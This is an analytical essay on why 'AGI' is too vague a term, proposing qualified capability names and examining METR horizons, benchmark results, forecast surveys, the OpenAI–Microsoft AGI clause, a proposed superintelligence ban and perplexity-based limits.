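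METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. In November METR added some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit Tao's suggestion that AI does best where strict checks can catch its errors.

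Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares 80% horizons. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours on METR's tasks, while Naam estimates about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Much of this gap may come from how well the people in the comparison know the project. METR times skilled professionals who are new to it, and someone who knows it well could be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a newcomer four hours might then take an insider only 24 minutes, which is not far from OpenAI's 16. But the companies were using newer models than Mythos Preview. Naam extrapolates METR's trend to those models and finds a 33-fold gap at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google, too large for familiarity alone to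 explain. These multiples depend on the extrapolation, but a substantial gap would remain without it.

### Checking where Ngo placed AI in 2023

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. METR's figures for software fit this well. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes that year, and o3's passed an hour in April 2025, about two years after Ngo wrote.

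The agreement at the low end is partly luck. GPT-4's score of four minutes is in a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a slightly better or worse model could have scored very differently.

Ngo's placement of existing systems looks too generous outside software. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for visual processing. Ngo's claim is more plausible if one counts language models and image-recognition programs together, although no single program could then do everything on his list.

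Ngo also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. Results from ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, suggest that this didn't happen. ShellBench tests AI agents on personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. Most office workers could check a few bills in ten minutes, but in one task the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

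It is therefore hard to say what level of t-AGI the best systems have reached. Astra's time horizon of one working week on METR's tasks does not make it a 1-week AGI, and nobody seems to have run the broad comparison with experts that Ngo's definition requires.

### How to write a qualified name

A qualified name states an ability's tasks and, where needed, the comparison group, time and other conditions. One can write one in six steps.

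1. State the tasks and how somebody judges the results. "Software engineering" is too vague, but "fixing reported bugs so that the program passes hidden tests" is clear. When METR (2026) updated its tests, it concluded that it needed to define which distribution of tasks it was measuring.
2. State the comparison group, including how well its members know the work. A newcomer and an insider may need very different amounts of time for the same job.
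3. State the time. Say whether it is a limit on the people, as in t-AGI, or a measure of how long the task is, as in METR's horizons.
4. State the tools, including the harness. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 with a harness called Pi but lost to it with Claude Code.
5. State the success rate and the number of attempts. Astra had the highest score on ShellBench, but it completed fewer than half of the tasks on all three of its identical attempts.
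6. State the cost, for both the system and the people.

METR also has a measure for the last step, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best of them were worth using for a small improvement but not for a large one, though newer models may do better.

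A name can leave out any of the six parts if changing that part wouldn't change whether the claim is true. For example, the name for the ability of a chess program that beats every human at any speed on an ordinary laptop can leave out time and cost. Most claims about current AI depend on several of these conditions, as well as on the date.

### What "human-level at programming" could mean in 2026

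The claim that AI is human-level at programming could rest on METR's tests or on results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed research tasks at the company without help. These tasks include more than programming, but the results are among the best evidence of how coding agents do in a real workplace.

| Part of the name | METR's tests | Work at OpenAI |
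|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks | The company's own AI research tasks |
| Comparison group | Skilled professionals new to the project | People doing the same work, by estimate |
| Human time | About a working week | 2 to 4 hours |
| Tools | A harness that METR chooses for each model | OpenAI's coding agents |
| Success rate | About 50% | 46% |
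| Cost | METR limits the time and text of each run | The median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices |

In words, the first claim would be: "In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed about half of the self-contained, computer-checked software tasks that take a skilled newcomer about a week." The second would be: "In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own." Both can be true, but someone who hears only "human-level at programming" can't tell which one the speaker means, even though the tasks in the first claim take people at least ten times as long as those in the second.

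The second claim also leaves out large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The rates are rising quickly, however. Between March and October, the success rate doubled from 23% on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

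At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the $2,400 cost would pay for 16 hours of human work, or two working days. Whether the agents are worth it depends on how much they get done in a day. OpenAI also pays less than list prices for its own models.

Neither claim justifies the term "human-level" yet, because neither includes a success rate for people. To measure this for METR's tasks, somebody could give skilled newcomers a week for each task and count how many tasks they finish. If they finished about half, Astra would match them under those conditions. For work in a real company, the comparison should be with its own employees. In November, Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

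A manager who reads that AI is human-level at programming might decide not to replace an engineer who is leaving. But if the engineer writes the code that runs finished models, the most relevant figure is OpenAI's 25%, and the manager should probably hire a replacement.

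## Checking whether specific names can do the work of "general"

The manager deciding whether to replace an engineer had a success rate for almost exactly the right kind of work. Usually, nobody has tested a system on the next task somebody wants it to do. People call a system "general" partly to say that it will probably handle such a task anyway. Specific names can therefore replace "general" only if they also help predict results on tasks that nobody has listed.

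### Why a list does not predict the next task

Suppose two systems have each passed the same 300 office tasks, and a company wants one of them to organise a move to a new building. The first system learned ways of planning and checking that carry over to the move. The second learned each of the 300 tasks separately, and it fails at the move. The company can't use the list of passed tasks to choose between the systems, because the list is the same for both, and a list of 3,000 tasks would have the same problem.

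Naming a distribution of tasks helps with part of this. Suppose the 300 tasks were a random sample of the company's requests over the past year. A system that failed 1% or more of such requests would have less than a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so the company can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. It couldn't infer this if somebody had picked the tasks by hand. Even with a random sample, the 1% is an average over requests like last year's, so if nobody moved office last year, it doesn't measure how well the system would handle the move.

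An average also can't show which tasks a system will fail, because it implies the same chance of success on every task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict these failures by describing what each task demands. Its 18 scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science and how unusual a question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, mostly from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

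One small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics in which a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, where demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so knowing only that the model "can reason mathematically" would not have helped predict the two scores.

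Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from the demands whether a model would answer a question correctly. They measured how often the program gave better odds to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on tasks left out of its training, and 75% on whole benchmarks left out. Its advantage over guessing on unfamiliar benchmarks was therefore about three quarters of its advantage on familiar tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the original article is GPT-4o's 88% on the ranking measure above, for familiar tasks, so the summary's figure may be unreliable.

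Scores on whole benchmarks are easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a model's other benchmark scores from five known scores with a median error of about 4.6 points, as one would expect if the scores share a common factor.

These results partly support broad descriptions, because some of a system's abilities evidently carry over to tasks it hasn't been tested on. They don't show that the word "general" is enough, since Zhou and colleagues needed 18 scales. Their tests also consisted of written questions, which are very different from organising an office move. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that the link between measured capabilities and particular real-world tasks is "often quite tenuous". The company's best approach is probably to work out what the move demands, such as keeping track of dozens of deadlines,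 and check how well the system has done on other work with the same demands.

### Whether intelligence belongs to a system on its own

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) give a deeper reason why success in one setting may not carry over to another. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that an agent has this disposition only together with its surroundings. Similarly, a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none of them can do it alone.

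Barack and Jaegle's main example involves three men with Alzheimer's disease. One finds his way around Manhattan efficiently with a notebook. Another has no notebook but eventually reaches the museum he is heading for, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. The third has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his car. They conclude that intelligence belongs to an "agent-in-context", such as the man together with his notebook and the streets, and that it exists only for particular tasks.

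They consider the objection that the notebook might be something the man needs rather than part of what is intelligent. A plant, for example, needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but the carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They answer that something belongs to the system if it is necessary for some types of task but not for all, so the notebook counts but the air he breathes doesn't. They admit that this won't settle every case. Whichever view is right, a claim about what the man can do has to mention the notebook, just as a claim about Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 has to mention the harness.

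Barack and Jaegle also conclude that AGI in the strict sense is impossible. An obvious objection is that somebody might build an AI that beats the smartest person at everything people now do. They answer that such an AI would exist in a changed world, where people would also have new tools and abilities, so comparing it with today's people would be unfair. This makes their claim very hard to refute, because one could explain away any success as a change of context.

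Their more modest conclusion, which is close to Majumdar's, is that "general" makes no sense without a qualifier. They point out that a collection of tests with a rule for combining the scores is itself one specific task, which is to get the highest combined score. To predict how a system will do in ordinary life, the tests and their conditions have to resemble ordinary life.

### Where one task ends and another begins

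If intelligence exists only for particular tasks, one needs to know what counts as a single task. Barack and Jaegle treat a mathematics exam with a calculator and the same exam without one as different tasks, because they require different skills. They reject the formal principle that two tasks differ if the mathematical description of one can't be reduced to that of the other. Two people may describe the same task differently, and two descriptions may agree on every case seen so far but not on later ones. Different tasks can also have the same description. For example, sorting invoices by amount and sorting patients by an urgency score are mathematically the same problem, but a nurse is also supposed to notice when a score looks wrong.

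Barack and Jaegle think this supports their view, because it makes any judgment of intelligence depend on how somebody has described the task. But it also creates a difficulty for them and for anyone who wants to replace "general" with named tasks. If every change of circumstances made a new task, we could learn nothing about the next case from any result. They reply that only some features of a situation change the context when they vary, but they decline to say which.

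A model's results can differ greatly between programming languages, so "coding" is not a specific enough name. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) gave several models 60 tasks in Python and 60 in Go. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in Python, solving 36% of the tasks, but solved only 15% in Go, where two other models scored slightly higher. Even "coding in Go" is not specific enough, because results also depend on the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) used different tasks, and most models did comparatively well in both Go and Python, while their results in JavaScript varied much more.

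In *SWE-Bench Pro*, models also succeeded less often on tasks that involved more files, and some solved almost nothing in certain projects. A system that codes well in small programs may therefore code poorly in large ones.

Success also depends on how the instructions are written. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark problems with the requests developers actually type. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem and little else, compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems. The researchers rewrote 381 benchmark problems in the style of real requests, without changing the task or its correct solution. Success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven.

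| Tasks | Original descriptions | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| All 381 | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Bug fixes | 59.4% | 49.0% |
| New features | 48.3% | 42.9% |

Suppose a team will use the model only if it solves at least half of the team's tasks. The model meets that threshold on the original descriptions as a whole and on the original bug fixes, but not in the other four cases.

The same experiment suggests when to stop splitting. Describing how the fixed program should behave raised success on bug fixes by about 8 points. Adding steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference, and the formality of the request hardly mattered. A name for this ability should therefore specify whether the instructions describe the desired behaviour, but it can leave out their tone. As with the other parts of a qualified name, a split is worth making only if it could affect a decision, and this rule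 doesn't require a theory of where tasks begin and end.

However, the rule requires a lot of data. Ten languages, five project sizes and four kinds of instruction make 200 categories, and testing each with 60 tasks would take 12,000 tasks. Even then, the results would be rough. Opus 4.5's score of 36% in Python has a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 48%. Dividing coding more finely leaves less evidence for each part, which is a good reason to report a broader average as well.

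### Dropping "intelligence" and keeping "general"

Barack and Jaegle keep the word "intelligence" and object to calling it general. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose the opposite. They would stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

G(M) = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

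Here Q is the distribution, t is a task drawn from it, and f(t) is model M's score on that task, between 0 and 1. Suppose 70% of an office's work is letters and 30% is accounts. If a model scores 0.9 on letters and 0.5 on accounts, its generality over that work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Dhar and colleagues find three assumptions behind tests of intelligence: that a system should do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks will keep representing them all, and that a real inner quality called intelligence explains success. They accept only the first. They note that the models that score highest on ARC-AGI are not always the ones whose answers people prefer, or the ones that do best at practical work. In their view, scores on different tests could correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands, so there is no need to assume a single underlying intelligence.

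They illustrate this with three engineers who design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence", but the games require incompatible things. The third succeeds by aiming for good average performance across all three. But this engineer knew about polo from the start, so the example doesn't show how the robot would do at a game its engineer hadn't planned for.

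Zhou and colleagues' results are also a reason to keep some talk of underlying abilities, because describing what tasks demanded helped to predict success on new benchmarks. However, they used many scales, so their results don't support going back to a single quantity called intelligence.

The best argument for measuring generality is statistical. Dhar and colleagues show that testing a model on *n* tasks drawn independently from Q, instead of one, reduces the error in its estimated average by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would make the estimate ten times as precise. But their final formula also treats extra questions within a task as equally useful to extra tasks, and this doesn't follow. Suppose a model's true success rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing it on nine tasks leaves a typical error of at least 10 points in the average, even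 with a million questions on each. Real benchmarks are also rarely independent, since several may test similar kinds of mathematics.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide important differences. One model may fail only at trivial tasks, and another with the same average may fail only at the hardest. They therefore also measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

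S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

In this formula, h is a level of difficulty, ψ(h) is the model's success rate at that level, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. They treat 1/S as a measure of generality, so a model counts as more general if it reliably solves tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails at harder ones.

This measure favours weak models when used alone. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another solves everything up to difficulty 4, the weaker one scores eight times as high for generality. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar strength.

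Barack and Jaegle would describe a high average over Q as skill at one particular task, but in practice the two proposals differ less than this suggests. Both require a statement of which tasks the ability covers, and neither gives much reason for confidence about performance on a new task unlike any of those.

### A vague destination

A vague word can be useful for a time, as a 2026 comparison by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving helps explain. A vague destination gives travellers a clear direction while they are far away, and they need an address only as they approach. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had made a similar point about a holiday in New York. People who live far away can agree to buy plane tickets, but later they have to choose between Brooklyn and Broadway. Two addresses ten miles apart may differ in direction by only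 about half a degree from 1,000 miles away, but they are in opposite directions for someone standing between them.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI systems could only do things like filter spam or recognise zip codes, people could use the term and be understood. But today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. Toner thinks the term may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

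Irving's comparison is a good defence of the old use of "AGI" as a contrast with narrow AI, but only for meanings that were in roughly the same direction. Someone who wanted a machine that could do any job and someone who wanted a conscious machine might have needed different research from the beginning.

The comparison doesn't defend the present use of "general", because it implies that people now need an address. Even someone arguing that today's systems are still far from any destination that matters would need to give an address, because they would have to say which destinations matter.

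The LessWrong post goes further and treats the disagreement about AGI as evidence that it is near. One commenter replied that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this doesn't show it is near. The commenter is right that people can disagree about a term simply because it was never clear. Test results are better evidence that AI is inside the cloud. Toner points out that the vagueness would have mattered less if AI had improved evenly, since it might then have met all the definitions at about the same time.

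Toner suggests that people who expect AI to cause a sudden change name the milestone and the reason it matters. For example, fully automated AI research might lead to much faster progress, and AI as adaptable as people might cause massive job losses. These descriptions still need tests, but a listener at least knows what the speaker is worried about.

### Whether new names become vague too

Replacement terms can lose their meaning too. "Strong AI" had already acquired a second meaning before "AGI" became popular. Toner notes that after ChatGPT appeared, people began using the term "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which was supposed to be distinct from "artificial general intelligence" despite the similar name. She thinks "superintelligence" is still useful because it is far enough from present systems. One of her readers disagreed because people were already using misleading definitions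 of it. If Toner is right about why "AGI" stopped being useful, "superintelligence" should have the same problem as AI gets closer to it.

Specific names can change meaning in other ways. Someone may shorten "a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's software tasks" to "AI can work alone for 16 hours", which is a different claim. What a name refers to can also change as the world does. Newsio (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, partly because a definition based on doing much of the world's work depends on what work people do, which keeps changing. OpenAI's president was still using the term about a year later, to talk about the AGI era.

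The best reply is that drift is easier to correct when a name includes its conditions. Anyone can compare the claim about working alone for 16 hours with METR's full description and see what is missing. Loose uses of "AGI" can't be checked this way because the term has no agreed original definition. This works only if whoever publishes a specific name keeps the full version available and says when the tasks change.

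### Risks from combined abilities

A more serious objection is that specific names may hide what abilities can do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability might first appear in a group of narrower AI agents, and that people might not recognise it immediately. In its example, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the report, so the group can do financial analysis that none of its members can do alone.

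An operator might also make a group of agents more capable without improving any individual agent. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that better communication and division of work could be enough, in which case tests of individual agents would not detect the change.

The same problem arises with single systems. Separate reports might describe a system as good at finding personal details, imitating voices and writing persuasive messages, without mentioning that it could combine these abilities to commit fraud. Even 20 named abilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody is likely to name every dangerous combination.

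Part of the answer is to test the combination of agents and give it its own name. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a group of agents can routinely do and no member can do alone. Such tests are necessary because agents' separate scores can overstate or understate what the group can do. If four agents each do one step of a four-step job correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another, the group finishes the job only 66% of the time. Asking only whether each agent is an AGI wouldn't reveal a dangerous group either.

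But testers can't name a combination of abilities they haven't thought of. To find one, they can specify a goal and leave the method open. For example, they could ask a group of agents to get a customer's password from a simulated bank, using any mix of abilities. They could then call what they measure "obtaining passwords from this simulated bank", which is specific even though nobody listed the abilities beforehand.

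## Wording a definition for a forecast, a contract or a law

Testers can rename what they measure whenever they learn something from a test, but people who write a survey question, a contract or a law have to choose the words in advance. Others then make plans, pay money or go to court based on those words.

### Two survey questions with answers 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The survey asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for every occupation, somebody could build machines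 that do it better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

For both questions, respondents were told to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But respondents forecast that it would come later. Using the original method, Adamczewski (2024) calculated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the forecasts give a 20% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2051, but more than a 50% chance that they will be able to do every task by then.

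Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 too, and do not know what causes them. It is unlikely to be a difference between the two groups of respondents, because the survey assigned questions at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. They suggest several other explanations:

- The occupations group had a warm-up. They first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
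- Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction.

The last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, states that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is the opposite of the question's wording. A later survey could test the first explanation by giving the warm-up to half of each group.

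The answers also depended on whether respondents had to give a date or a probability, even though the definition of high-level machine intelligence was the same. Those who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put a 50% chance 34 years away.

Adamczewski combined the answers to the tasks and occupations questions, partly because he found that people report the earlier date far more often. He also averaged them differently, which gave a median of 2073. That is a fairer summary of the survey than 2047 alone, but it isn't an answer to either question respondents saw.

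### Newer forecasts with other definitions

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it doesn't seem to have published them since. Other groups have published newer forecasts with different wording.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
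| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI meets a detailed definition of AGI | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2030 figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which calls its milestone "HLMI", for human-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues use "HLMI" for high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks and a limit on cost. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used it for machines that together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A chart that combines these forecasts under "HLMI" therefore compares three different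 events.

The expert panel's definition is the most detailed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. If a worker costs $50 an hour, a system that does the same work for $200 can count as AGI under this definition, but it fails the 2023 survey's requirement that the system be cheaper than the worker.

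It is easy to misquote the panel's answer. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. The chance of it happening by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts' 75% point is 2065, which makes 60% by then, so even odds fall somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

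In an earlier round, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and mistakenly reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the share of panelists who choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also certain that those panelists will be wrong. The institute then corrected its report.

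Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some of it, but that people with similar training looking at the same data still come to very different views. Clear wording also doesn't make a forecast accurate. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and it took about three. But because the milestone was specific, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong.

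### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. For years, their agreement said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, which was too vague to establish when that had happened.

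In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. Under the unpublished agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This is a poor definition of intelligence. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow system that places advertisements, while a system that surpassed people at everything would not qualify if its owner gave it away. The definition makes more sense as a contract term, because it lets investors collect their agreed return before they lose their rights. But the two sides could have written that condition without mentioning AGI. The reported wording also referred to systems' *ability* to generate the profits, so they could still have argued about whether a system qualified before the money came in.

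Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until it declared AGI. Declaring it two years early would save OpenAI $10 billion, so Microsoft would have good reason to distrust any declaration, even an honest one.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had been achieved. Its new agreement with Microsoft also made fewer terms depend on whether that had happened, and an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced in April removed that condition from most of the others.

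| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

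The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Greg Brockman's statement in September that he thought AGI had arrived therefore did not affect the payments.

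The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, so the difficulty of defining AGI doesn't fully explain why the clause failed. But the new terms use dates and a maximum sum, which an accountant can check. These are enough to determine when payments stop without a theory of intelligence.

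### A law against superintelligence

A legislator who fears what a system could do can't use a date or a sum of money in place of a definition. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not passed. The bill targets superintelligent AI and systems with any of the traits it lists as "precursors". It would also pause the development of advanced AI.

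If a law banned only superintelligence, a regulator might be unable to prove that a system was superintelligent until somebody had built and tested it, which is what the law is meant to prevent. A list of precursors, or earlier warning signs, lets the regulator act sooner. But existing systems may already show some of these signs. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

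The effect of a definition that lists several traits depends on its aggregation rule, which says how the traits combine. A law might ban AI systems based on three precursors: writing software without help, copying themselves to another computer, and persuading people better than a trained salesperson does. If one trait is enough, the law bans ordinary coding agents. If a system must have all three, a developer can avoid the ban by making the system slightly less persuasive, even if it could spread across the internet and rewrite itself. The drafters could instead ban only the combinations they fear most, but they would have to identify those combinations in advance.

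In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This names an activity instead of a level of intelligence, so inspectors could look for it in a company's records. The ban would still need a threshold for how much AI may contribute. AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies, so a ban on any AI contribution to building AI would cover what they do now. A ban on research with no human involvement might never apply to a company that kept one person to approve the results.

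### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI companies to agree on numerical limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

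Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

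The measure has some advantages for a treaty or an industry agreement. A computer can calculate it before a company releases a model, without judges or a human workforce to test against. It also changes gradually, and larger models with more training have generally been both better at predicting text and more capable.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. It can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit on perplexity could still use it to improve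 its model.

The harness's large effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score supports the first objection. The model was the same with either harness, so its perplexity on any fixed text was also the same.

The measure is also easy to game unless the rule is very precise. A company could train its model on a harmful skill that hardly comes up in the test passages. It could also change the tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model predicts. If the sentence above were split into eight tokens instead of four, and the model still gave the whole sentence a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would halve to 2, the eighth root of 256, although the model predicted the sentence no better. Measuring uncertainty per character solves this problem, but somebody still has to choose the text and keep it secret.

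A limit on how far AI may exceed humans also needs a human score. People don't normally assign probabilities to every possible next word, so researchers would have to estimate people's perplexity indirectly. Even then, a model that predicts text twice as well as people is not twice as good at chemistry or fraud. A model's perplexity could reasonably trigger further tests, but those tests would have to measure the abilities that the limit is meant to control.

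### A framework for judging definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers a procedure for deciding whether a definition is fit for uses like these. Its framework, DAF-AGI (the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI), rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Could competent people apply it as a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust after seeing how a system did?
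3. Does it say whether a system has to set its own goals?
4. Does it state the standard or comparison group precisely?
5. Will the same rule mean the same thing later, with any changes recorded and applied only to future results?

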